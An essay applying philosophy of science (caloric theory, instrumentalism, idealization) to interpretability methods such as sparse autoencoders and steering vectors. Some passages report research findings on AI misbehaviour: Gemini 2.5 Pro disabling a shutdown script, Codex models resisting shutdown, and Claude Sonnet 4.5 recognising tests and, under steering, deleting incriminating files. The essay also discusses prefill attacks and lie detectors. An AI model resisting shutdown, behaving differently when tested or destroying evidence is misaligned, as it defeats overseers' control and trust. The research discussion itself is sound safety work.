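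One of his arguments is that believing a theory is true is riskier than believing only that it is empirically adequate. The first belief includes the second, so it can be wrong in more ways. No observation could expose the extra errors, and the extra belief gives no new predictions about what we can observe.

Realists answer that truth does help when people combine theories. Anything that follows from two true theories together is also true, but two empirically adequate theories can give false predictions when combined. Similarly, two steering vectors may each have the expected effect alone but an unexpected one when a researcher adds both. Van Fraassen replied that scientists test a combination of theories before trusting it and usually have to revise it, which is also the sensible thing to do with steering vectors.

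### What is there to observe in a network?

Van Fraassen drew the line between the observable and the unobservable at the limits of the human senses. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because an astronaut who flew close enough would see them. An electron in a cloud chamber is unobservable because we see only the trail of droplets it leaves.

The line between observable and unobservable is harder to draw in a neural network. A researcher with access to the model can print every weight and every activation for any input. Nobody can see the electric charges in the chip that store these numbers, but the printout is as observable as the reading on a meter. If we count the numbers as observable, then most of what a careful realist says about feature directions concerns observable things. The claim that a probe labels 99 percent of Othello squares correctly covers games that nobody has played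 yet. Those games are unobserved but not unobservable, since anyone could play them and check the labels. We can also test the claim that adding a certain vector changes the network's moves.

A constructive empiricist can believe all of this. She would suspend judgement on whether a direction represents a concept and whether it is one of the units in which the network really computes, because the same numbers can be divided up in other ways and they come without labels.

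Counting activations as observable also makes her standard much harder to meet. An empirically adequate description has to get all the observable facts right, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave part of the activations unexplained, so by van Fraassen's standard she cannot accept an SAE's description of the activations.

She could respond by counting only the network's outputs as the facts to get right. But then she would have to accept two descriptions equally whenever they predict the same text, even if one predicts the activations very badly. Or she could settle for approximate adequacy, which needs a measure and a tolerance just as approximate truth does. Instrumentalists in interpretability mostly choose something closer to the second option, holding that a concept is warranted for a particular use if it works well enough in that use. This standard is weaker than van Fraassen's, and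 its best support comes from the history of science.

### A useful theory of a fluid that does not exist

Thinkers from Pierre Duhem and Henri Poincaré to Larry Laudan have pointed to a long series of successful theories that scientists later rejected, and have asked why our own theories should fare better (Stanford 2003). Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction. Newman's *Beyond Structural Realism* explains that Laudan's 1981 version turned attention to the link between success and truth. If past theories were successful but false, the success of a present theory does not show that it is true. This directly attacks the second premise of the no-miracles argument, that the success of a theory far from the truth would be a miracle.

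The caloric theory is one of the best cases for Laudan. From the late eighteenth century until the middle of the nineteenth, many scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, whose particles repelled one another. They thought caloric flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The theory explained why most things expand when heated, and it correctly predicted the final temperature of hot iron dropped into cold water.

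In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory of heat to work out how efficient a steam engine could be. He compared the engine to a water wheel. Water does work by falling from a higher level to a lower one, and he thought caloric does work by falling from a hot boiler to a cold condenser.

Suppose a perfectly reversible engine, which can also run backwards without loss, takes 100 units of heat from the boiler and delivers 40 units of work. Suppose also that a better engine delivers 50 units of work from the same heat between the same temperatures. We can use 40 of those units to run the reversible engine backwards, which returns 100 units of heat to the boiler. The boiler is then as it was at the start, and so is the condenser, because in Carnot's theory heat is a substance, caloric, that is never destroyed. Yet 10 units of work are left over, produced from nothing. Carnot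 took this to be impossible and concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one. All reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must therefore be equally efficient, whether they run on steam or air.

This conclusion is correct and is still in physics textbooks, but the proof is wrong. An engine turns some of its heat into work, so the reversible engine in the example passes only 60 units to the condenser and the better one only 50. When the reversible engine runs backwards, it takes 60 units out of the condenser while the other engine puts 50 in. The 10 units of work therefore come from heat in the condenser, not from nothing, and Carnot's contradiction disappears. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson saved the theorem with a new law that no engine can do work just by drawing heat from a single body, which is what the two engines would do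 together.

Carnot's contemporaries had little chance of noticing from their engines that the caloric theory was mistaken. These engines turned only a few percent of their heat into work, so almost as much heat reached the condenser as left the boiler. An instrumentalist can say that engineers were entitled to use the theory for engines like these, whether or not the caloric fluid existed.

### What realists try to save

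Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, answers Laudan partly by shortening the list of successful but false theories. If many of them were immature or never really successful, too few remain to support a general conclusion. But Blunt, in *The Machine Scientists*, describes a version of the argument that needs only one example. Realists claim that mature, successful theories are approximately true, so one that is far from true would be a counterexample. Psillos accepts that the caloric theory was mature and successful, and that scientists later rejected it.

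His main reply is therefore that the false part of the theory did not produce the success. He argued in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) that the laws of heat measurement and Carnot's theory did not depend on heat being a material substance, and that thermodynamics later preserved them as approximately true. The arithmetic above supports him on the theorem, which holds without the fluid, but less so on the proof, because the indestructibility of caloric was an essential step in it.

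A similar dispute concerns the speed of sound. Newton's formula gave a value about 15 percent too low because it assumed that the air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes. Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by pointing out that the wave compresses air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, which makes the air stiffer. He explained the heating as caloric being squeezed out from between the particles of air. A realist can point out that his result requires only that the air heats up. Critics of Psillos answer that beliefs about caloric were central to how scientists like Laplace succeeded. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since an assumption can lead someone to a result that doesn't depend on it. But the no-miracles argument is supposed to explain why scientists' predictions came true, and if they used false assumptions to make those predictions,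 its defenders have to explain why this did not matter.

John Worrall argues that a theory's success is evidence that it has the right structure, meaning that it correctly describes the relations between things, even if it is badly wrong about what those things are. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel treated light as a vibration in an elastic ether that fills all of space, and derived equations for how much light glass reflects at each angle. The ether does not exist, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is a wave in the electromagnetic field.

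A realist of this kind would believe that some quantity in a network's activations rises when a concept is present, and that adding a vector of a certain length changes the output by a certain amount, but would take no position on whether features are the right sort of thing to believe in. In practice, this view is hard to distinguish from instrumentalism.

Both replies are easier to give after a theory has been replaced, when we can see from its successor which parts were worth keeping. In 1824 nobody could test whether a steam engine depended on caloric by removing it. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by replacing a supposed feature direction with a random one of the same length and repeating the experiment.

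### Olah on caloric

In 2024 Chris Olah of Anthropic used the caloric theory of heat to defend work on the linear representation hypothesis. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that everything he had seen was consistent with the hypothesis, although some results from very small models were still unresolved. He raised the objection that it may be dangerous to invest so much in something nobody knows to be true, and answered that science is full of theories that were wrong but still taught people a lot. He credited the comparison with caloric to his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist. Olah said that it is hard to design an experiment that refutes caloric, and that people who believed in it did a lot of useful work, including developing "the original combustion engines".

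If this means steam engines, the dates do not fit, because Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, decades before anyone proposed the caloric theory. Carnot's theorem is a safer example.

Olah's point was about how researchers should spend their time. He compared the approach he favors to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers take a framework for granted and develop it as far as they can. He thinks society benefits when some people are "almost irrationally dedicated" to a hypothesis, because they either make progress or show everyone else that a serious attempt has failed. He also said they should be able to step back and "recognize the appropriate level of confidence".

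None of this implies that the linear representation hypothesis is justified, even in the instrumentalist's sense, where justification comes from a record of success. By 1820 a chemist had good reason to use caloric to calculate how much ice a piece of hot iron would melt, because such calculations had been right many times. Olah's argument would have applied equally well in the first week of caloric theory, before it had any record of success.

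### Judging by tasks

The clearest statement of something like instrumentalism within interpretability is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads. The team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead concentrate on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) turn out well.

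Many of these problems concern future models, which nobody can study yet. The team therefore chooses a goal, which it calls a North Star, then looks for a proxy task that can give researchers a clear result on today's models. For instance, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, a proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good only if succeeding at it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the goal.

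The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations while using few directions at a time. The numbers improved, but the researchers felt they had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. They did not know what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error had to be for a given purpose. Realists who define approximate truth by a tolerance must also decide how much error is acceptable.

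The team learned more when they tried to use SAEs for something. SAEs were helpful for discovering things about a model that nobody had thought to look for. But simpler methods usually did better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind, including on unfamiliar data, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. The team now thinks even attempts at full reverse-engineering should be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

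It also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. The team wanted to know why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. While solving a series of maths problems, the model was warned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers explained this behaviour without examining the model's activations. They first read the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, which suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

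However, the explanation may not apply to other models. In follow-up work the team cites, the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is work at Anthropic that the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes in detail. Before releasing the model in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that would expose its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action in any of them, but in over 80 percent it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well because it recognised the test, the result would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

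The researchers looked for directions connected with this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness. They made four vectors from pairs of prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Ten more came from an SAE and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They then steered the model in the opposite direction to each vector, at every position, and reran the scenarios.

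With each of the 14 vectors, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested. With some, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 percent of the scenarios. For most of the vectors, the rate of misbehavior was either zero or between 1 and 5 percent.

A strong enough push in any direction might have made the model behave badly. To check this, the researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen SAE directions, scaled to the same length as the other SAE vectors. These had less effect on how often the model mentioned a test, and none of them produced a misaligned action. The results on two other sets of scenarios were weaker:

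| Scenarios | Answers that mention a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On research sabotage, "a few percent" means one or a few cases out of 50. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the invented temptations and over 40 percent of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models comes partly, but not entirely, from recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* also stresses that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

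Google DeepMind's summary is less cautious, describing the steering as revealing that Sonnet 4.5 did show misalignment, at a rate of roughly 8 percent. That was the highest rate from any of the 14 vectors, so it does not estimate how often the unsteered model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real. The experiment gives some reason to think the 0 percent figure was too low, but hardly shows by how much.

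The team also sees the case as a win for simple methods over SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda stressed that a vector from a single pair of prompts had worked. Anthropic's results are more mixed. In a second experiment, another model led Sonnet 4.5 through long conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour. At least two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of them came from the SAE. The SAE had also helped start the investigation. Researchers had used it to compare the finished model with an earlier version, and found that directions for fake and fictional content had become more active on tests of misalignment.

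The instrumentalist needs more than the fact that steering changed the behaviour. Anthropic used steering to find out how the ordinary model would act if it did not suspect a test. The steered model is informative about this only if steering removed the suspicion and changed little else. That is a claim about what the vectors represent, and the usefulness of the experiment depends on whether it is at least roughly true.

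Anthropic and Google DeepMind both note that a vector could combine test recognition with something like ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it makes the model less ethical directly, rather than by weakening its recognition of tests. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the SAE features do not seem to be about ethics, but it cannot rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual even when an unsteered model misbehaves.

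The researchers also checked whether the SAE features matter when nobody is steering the model. They took ten answers to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned the test too often for a useful comparison. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. On this evidence, the features account for a small part of the model's ordinary good behaviour.

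An instrumentalist can answer that all of these checks are predictions about what the network does. On this view, "the vector represents being tested" is shorthand for predictions such as that vectors made by different methods will have similar effects and that random ones will not. The most important prediction is how the model will behave when it does not suspect a test, and this is hard to check on Sonnet 4.5 itself. Researchers can instead train a model to behave differently under evaluation, so that they know in advance what steering should uncover. The researcher Tim Hua has trained several such models.

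### When the task is a prediction

A proxy task doesn't need an obvious connection to safety. For research that aims at understanding, Google DeepMind says that the task can be to make a falsifiable prediction and test it. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply, and researchers can test this.

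In another project, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. So the researchers had the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and induced the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

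In a project on hallucination, researchers found SAE directions that seemed to be active when a model recognised a name. Steering along them could make the model invent facts about people it did not know, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers point out that one could cheat and find a vector with this effect by searching for whatever changes the model's willingness to answer. These directions were more interesting because the search that found them had nothing to do with refusing to answer. Realists give new predictions more weight than old ones for the same reason.

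This makes the programme less instrumentalist than its slogans suggest. In his talk, Nanda said that objective tasks help researchers find insights that are true, and that researchers need a further check on whether those insights are useful. In its post, the team also suggests that networks really do have some orderly structure, which drives their behaviour in broad outline, and a long tail of messier rules of thumb, about which researchers have learned very little. A realist could agree with all of this, and would disagree with the team mainly about approximation error, which the team does not regard as a useful measure of progress.

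Some critics object to letting tasks guide research at all. *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), by the interpretability researcher David Bau, compares the team's programme to spectacle-making in Venice around 1600, which was enormously useful. Galileo then pointed lenses of the same Venetian glass at the sky, where there was nothing of practical value to see, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau notes that most philosophers of the time had dismissed the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun as a "mere calculating trick".

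The story is awkward for an instrumentalist who thinks a theory never needs to be more than a calculating trick. It is less awkward for van Fraassen, who counts planets and moons as observable and would want a true account of how they move. For research policy, the story supports doing some work with no task in view. Google DeepMind accepts this, but the team thinks curiosity-driven work is already too common. It advises researchers to set a time limit for exploring and then look for a task that could confirm their findings. Its own target is two weeks, but it expects the right length to vary by project.

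### When the measure drifts from the goal

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. A school that trains its pupils only for the exam may raise their marks without teaching them much, and a proxy task can go wrong in the same way. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its reasoning openly admits the lie, as in "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a set of such cases and still miss every lie the model doesn't announce.

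The team answers that researchers should keep looking for ways that success at the task could fail to advance the goal, test their methods on different kinds of data, and change the task when it no longer serves the goal. This is good advice, but it does not explain how researchers would know when to change the task. The goal concerns models that do not exist yet, so nobody can compare the task with it directly, and a search for weaknesses will find only those that someone thinks of.

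A realist would add that it helps to know why a method works. Someone who understood that engines turn heat into work could have predicted that caloric calculations would get worse as engines became more efficient, while someone who knew only that the calculations had always worked would have had to wait for them to fail. The instrumentalist can reply that if she kept measuring, she would notice the errors growing as engines improved. This is fair when errors grow gradually and do little harm, but some failures of a safety method would be sudden and seriously harmful.

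Researchers can also test for drift before it happens. One commenter on the team's post discussed prefill attacks, in which the researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. These attacks may work only because current models do not expect them, so the commenter proposed training a model to expect them and checking whether they still succeed. Nanda preferred to study problems in real models where possible, arguing that artificial ones may have their own quirks.

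The Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows how easily the optimisation can start. Jack Lindsey, who led that work, told the Google DeepMind team that it would be a mistake to search for the vector that produces the most misbehaviour. Researchers should adjust the steering until it suppresses awareness of the test, without tuning for the rate of misbehaviour, since that is what they want to measure. However, Anthropic writes that it tuned the steering strength by hand to maximise "observable effects" without making the text incoherent. If those effects included misbehaviour, the tuning raised the rate that the experiment was meant to measure. The random directions offer some protection against this, because they had the same strength as the other SAE vectors and produced no misbehaviour.

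In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh replies with an objection about the field as a whole. The pragmatic programme is meant to judge research both by whether it helps us understand a model and by whether it improves some chosen measure. Yogesh expects the second test to crowd out the first, because everyone can see whether a number has gone up, and "we learned something about the model" will come to mean only that the number went up. Interpretability research also has to compete on that number with methods that never look inside the model and are cheaper to run. The projects that survive will then be those that beat the cheaper methods, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

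This is a prediction about how researchers will behave, and Yogesh supports it with one main example and no figures. The team offers a partial answer by being willing to count any falsifiable prediction as a task. But it also advises against stating test results purely in interpretability terms, and prefers evidence such as a change in how often a model resorts to blackmail. A finding about a network's internal workings that led to no such visible change would score poorly.

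Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It uses a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic acknowledged that the translating model might make its own inferences and describe something the activation does not contain. Its sentences could still predict behaviour well, because a capable language model can often predict what another will do. But if a monitor reports that a model was thinking about being tested, and nothing in the activation corresponds to this, anyone who tries to steer the model away from that thought will be trying to change something that isn't in the activation.

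## The idealization case: known falsehoods can be justified, under conditions

A defender of idealization admits that a description is false but keeps using it, whereas an instrumentalist can leave open whether it is true. For feature directions, the defender accepts that features interfere with one another and that some of them curve, but still uses a description in which they are straight and don't interfere.

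*The Philosophy of 'As If'* (1911), by the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, is the classic statement of this attitude. Vaihinger separated hypotheses, which scientists propose as possibly true and try to verify, from fictions, which they know to be false and must justify by their usefulness. One of his examples was Adam Smith's practice of treating people as if self-interest were their only motive in economic life. Evidence that people are sometimes generous would refute this as a hypothesis but not as a fiction, because those who use a fiction already know it is false.

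Fictionalists about scientific models take a similar view. On their account, "the activation is a sum of independent features" describes an imaginary network, much as Conan Doyle's sentences describe Sherlock Holmes, and how closely any real network resembles it is a separate question. McEwan (2014) argues against treating models this way in general in *A Study of the Discursive Aspect of Scientific Theorizing and Modeling*. He thinks scientists often use a model's sentences and equations to describe the real system directly, and his main example is the London model of superconductivity. On either view, anyone who uses a false description has to explain which claims about the real network they want us to believe.

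### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

Economists argued about this at length in the mid-twentieth century. Critics of the standard theory complained that businessmen do not, and perhaps cannot, work out how to maximize their profits. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that "the only relevant test" of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. The essay's best-known example, quoted by Evonomics, is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The formulas predict his shots well even though nobody thinks he calculates anything, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get the same results some other way.

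Friedman also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki finds that Friedman's essay mixes two claims: that unrealistic assumptions do no harm and that they are a merit. They can't be a merit in general. Ignoring air pressure when predicting a cannonball's fall is unrealistic, but assuming infinite pressure would be even more unrealistic and would make the prediction useless. Unrealistic assumptions can also do harm. For example, assuming that buyers know as much about each car as sellers do would undermine a theory of the used-car market.

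Mäki also finds a more careful view in the essay, where Friedman says the relevant question about assumptions is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations" for the purpose. Friedman asks why it is worse to ignore a businessman's costs than the colour of his eyes, and answers that costs make more difference to what the businessman does. He says we find this out by comparing how far the predictions miss with each factor included and with it left out. This comparison tests the effect of omitting one factor rather than whether the whole theory predicts well.

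Scholars still disagree about how to classify Friedman's position. Mäki thinks one can rewrite Friedman's essay as a realist statement. Nurmi, in *F-TWIST, RATIONAALISUUS JA POLIITTISET INSTITUUTIOT*, also reads the unrealistic assumptions as idealizations but expects Friedman would have rejected this reading, since it would mean giving up instrumentalism. Hoyningen-Huene connects the essay to the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types and thinks "instrumentalist or realist?" is the wrong question.

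### Musgrave's reply

Musgrave (1981), in *‘UNREAL ASSUMPTIONS’ IN ECONOMIC THEORY*, argued that Friedman had gone wrong by failing to distinguish three types of assumption. The instruction "ignore the air" can illustrate all of them:

- A negligibility assumption says that a factor has too small an effect to matter. This is what someone means who drops a cannonball from a tower and ignores the air.
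- A domain assumption says where the theory applies. For a feather, "ignore the air" may mean that the formula holds only in a vacuum chamber, or where the air is too thin to matter.
- A heuristic assumption sets a factor aside to make the theory easier to develop. A gunnery instructor may teach the path of a shell without air first and add the air a week later.

Friedman's dictum works poorly for domain assumptions, because a theory whose required conditions rarely occur applies to very little, which makes it less significant. The dictum works better for negligibility assumptions, but only because they are not really false. For example, "there is no air" is false, but it can be restated as the true claim that the air makes no noticeable difference to this cannonball. A realist can therefore accept many idealizations after restating them in this way.

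*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, a series of blog posts, suggests that people who work on machine learning could learn from this dispute. One claim we can apply it to is "features are independent straight directions", where "independent" means free of interference and "straight" means that each feature needs only one dimension. In the example of three features represented by arrows 120 degrees apart, the directions are straight but not independent.

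As a negligibility claim, the sentence means that interference is too small to matter for a given use. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever the readout of the first feature is above 0.4. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, interference cuts their readouts to 0.5. The alarm still goes off, so the interference is negligible for this monitor on such inputs. With a threshold of 0.6, the monitor would miss the feature. It would never give a false alarm, because strengths are never negative, so other features can only lower a readout. To test the claim, a researcher has to compare the results with and without interference, for a particular use and on the inputs that will occur in it.

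As a domain claim, the sentence means that readouts are correct when at most one feature is active. It doesn't cover other inputs, so errors there don't count against it, but the researcher has to test whether the inputs that matter lie within the domain. The activation alone may not show this. The three arrows add up to zero, so strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same activation as strengths of 1, 0 and 0. The researcher would have to examine the text, or know from elsewhere how often the features occur together, to tell whether one feature is active or all three.

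As a heuristic claim, the sentence is a first step, and the test is whether anyone takes the next one and whether it helps. Suppose we know that the third feature is absent and we get readouts of 0.5 and 0.5. Each readout is the feature's own strength minus half of the other's:

first strength − 0.5 × second strength = 0.5

second strength − 0.5 × first strength = 0.5

The only solution is 1 and 1, so the correction recovers the true strengths. Engels and colleagues made a similar correction to the assumption of straightness when they described the days of the week as a circle.

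A researcher can avoid all of these tests by switching between claims. If interference changes the results, she can say that the description was only meant for inputs without it. If such inputs are rare, she can say that the description was only a first approximation. Each retreat may be reasonable, but it weakens the claim, and results that depended on the earlier claim lose their support. Someone who builds a safety monitor, for example, needs interference to be negligible on the monitor's inputs, and the prospect of a later theory that accounts for interference doesn't meet that need.

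### How a falsehood can help people understand

Musgrave's distinctions let us read some false assumptions as true claims about what does not matter. The philosophers of science Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik give falsehood itself a larger role.

Elgin compares models with samples. A tailor's swatch shows a cloth's colour and weave, but nobody infers that the cloth comes in small squares with zigzag edges. In her terms, the swatch exemplifies the colour, which means it has the colour and draws attention to it. A false model can likewise exemplify a feature it shares with its target.

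The ideal gas law is the standard example. Under this law, pressure × volume = amount of gas × a constant × temperature. In the model behind the law, as Elgin describes it, the molecules are perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but real gases at low pressure share the relation between pressure, volume and temperature that the imaginary gas exemplifies. This relation is easier to see in the imaginary gas, where no other effects obscure it.

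How closely a real gas follows the ideal gas law depends on the conditions. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 27 degrees Celsius in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only about 0.4 percent higher than the van der Waals equation does. In half a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar (a bar is roughly atmospheric pressure) and the van der Waals equation about 40.

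Potochnik defends idealizations that leave out factors that matter. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) retells her example of vampire bats. A bat has to feed every night, and if it fails, others may feed it blood from their own meal. Biologists explained how this could evolve with a model in which two bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. Bats that help those who help them do better in the long run, so the behaviour spreads. The model assumes that the population is infinite and that the bats reproduce asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, and both population size and sexual reproduction affect how real traits spread. The biologists left out these effects because they would hide the pattern being studied, the long-term reward for helping.

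This fits none of Musgrave's types well. The omitted factors are not negligible, no real population is infinite, and the model would be worth keeping even if nobody added the missing factors. The biologist still has to believe that the reward for helping is at work among real bats. If it were not, the model would be correct mathematics with no bearing on bats. A realist can argue that our understanding comes from this true claim, and that the false assumptions only make it easier to find. Potochnik could answer that we would not have found the claim, or been able to grasp it, without those assumptions.

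A feature direction might be a similar idealization. A network's refusal to answer a question has a huge number of causes, down to individual weights. A description in terms of a few directions could isolate one pattern, such as a stronger "danger" readout making refusal more likely, without accounting for everything else in the activation. Researchers would then need to check whether the real network has this pattern.

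### Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations

Fleisher applies this view of idealization to methods that explain an AI system with a second, simpler model. His main example is LIME. Suppose a neural network rejects a loan application. LIME makes many small changes to the application, records how the network's decision changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which facts mattered most, such as the applicant's debts. Unlike an SAE, LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

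Critics say that such explanations are mere rationalizations. The simple model computes something quite different from the network and sometimes disagrees with it, so people who rely on it may only think they understand the decision. Fleisher accepts both facts and denies that they rule out understanding, since both are also true of the ideal gas law and real gases. He lists three benefits that idealizations bring, and treats them as signs that a falsehood is an idealization and not just a mistake:

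- They make the model simple enough for people to grasp.
- They flag what does not matter, for example by setting the effect of collisions between molecules to zero.
- They focus attention on one causal pattern.

He thinks LIME has all of these. It produces a short list of weights, sets minor factors to zero, and concentrates on small changes, which are usually the ones an applicant could make.

These signs are weak evidence on their own. Fleisher notes that a simple, plainly false model is easy to invent, and he counts the signs only when a model also predicts well and has other virtues. Flagging is especially hard to apply to SAEs. Anyone trained in physics recognizes the missing collisions as a deliberate simplification. But when a concept is missing from an SAE's output, it may be absent from the activation, it may be too weak to register, or the dictionary may have no direction for it.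 Only the second case is close to what a physicist means by leaving out collisions.

Fleisher argues that nothing in principle stops simplified explanations from giving real understanding, but he concedes that successful ones may be rare at present. For example, different methods often pick out different facts as the main reason for the same decision.

### Sullivan's criteria

In *SIDEs* ("separating idealizations from deceptive explanations"), Sullivan (2024) asks how to tell whether a particular explanation succeeds as an idealization. She starts with a failed idealization in a 2021 model of the spread of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and RIVM later dropped the limit. The ideal gas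 law is also false, yet it succeeds as an idealization, so falsehood alone cannot explain why the nitrogen model failed.

Sullivan's framework has four stages. First, researchers say what the explanation is for. They then name the kind of idealization they are using and justify it for that purpose. Next, they turn its standards into rules that an experiment can test. Finally, they check that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

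The stages have to fit together. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant mainly because of her race. If the explanation is meant to tell her what she could do to get a loan, it can leave out her race, which she can't change, and mention only her debts. The same explanation would badly mislead her if she took it as the reason for the decision.

For the second stage, Sullivan tries out minimalist idealization, an account by the philosopher Michael Strevens. A minimalist keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. She offers three ways to turn this into a rule:

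| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | The explanatory model gives the same output as the original for every input. |
| Elimination | Removing any combination of the supposedly irrelevant factors leaves the original's decision unchanged. |
| Prob | One of the other rules holds with a probability above a chosen threshold. |

LIME and a similar method, SHAP, do poorly by these standards. In a 2019 comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85 percent of the time, so it failed the map rule. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. But Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can build a classifier for which LIME and SHAP hide the factor that matters most, which suggests that they don't reliably satisfy elimination either.

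### One activation under Sullivan's criteria

To see how the criteria would apply to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), suppose a language model refuses to answer a question about mixing household chemicals. At the last word of the question, 50 directions in the SAE's dictionary are active. A researcher attributes the refusal to three of them, which she has labelled "toxic gas", "request for instructions" and "refusal". Her explanation leaves out the other 47 and the SAE's reconstruction error.

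The explanation could be meant to show why the model refused, or to list everything the model represents at that point. It fails as a list because it omits 47 directions, but it may still explain the refusal. If the researcher presents it as a minimalist idealization, she is claiming that what she left out makes no difference to whether the model refuses.

She can adapt the map rule by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the model's answers. But this tests the whole dictionary on all inputs, while her explanation concerns one activation. It also doesn't test her choice of three directions out of 50. If the model's decision to refuse stays the same on 95 percent of inputs, the SAE passes the prob version with a threshold of 90 percent, but this refusal may still be among the other 5 percent. Sullivan thinks a probable reason may be good enough for someone debugging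 a system, but not for someone who wants to know the actual reason for one decision.

The elimination rule fits the case better. Sullivan states it for the facts that go into a model, but we can also apply it to the parts of an activation. The researcher can't test it just by removing everything she left out at once and checking that the model still refuses, because the omitted parts can cancel one another. Suppose the model refuses whenever a certain total is above zero. The three reported directions together contribute 1, the reconstruction error contributes 2, one unreported direction contributes −2, and the rest contribute nothing. The total is 1, so the model refuses. If the researcher removes everything she left out, the total is still 1. But if she removes only the error, the total falls to −1 and the model answers the question, so the error made a difference that the first test could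 not detect.

The rule therefore covers every combination of omitted parts. The 47 directions and the error make 48 parts, which have about 281 trillion combinations. Nobody can test them all, so the researcher would remove each part separately, try some of the larger groups, and report how many she tried. This would give her evidence, but not proof, that the explanation passes.

Finally, the researcher has to consider her readers. Physicists know which parts of the ideal gas law are false, but someone who reads three labels in a report will probably not know about the other 47 directions. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, stresses that explanations can deceive people unintentionally, through the limits of a method and the biases of its users. Giving readers all 50 directions may not help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma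 between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendlier ones that are only loosely connected to what the model did. The researcher could keep the three labels and also report how many directions she left out and which removals she tested.

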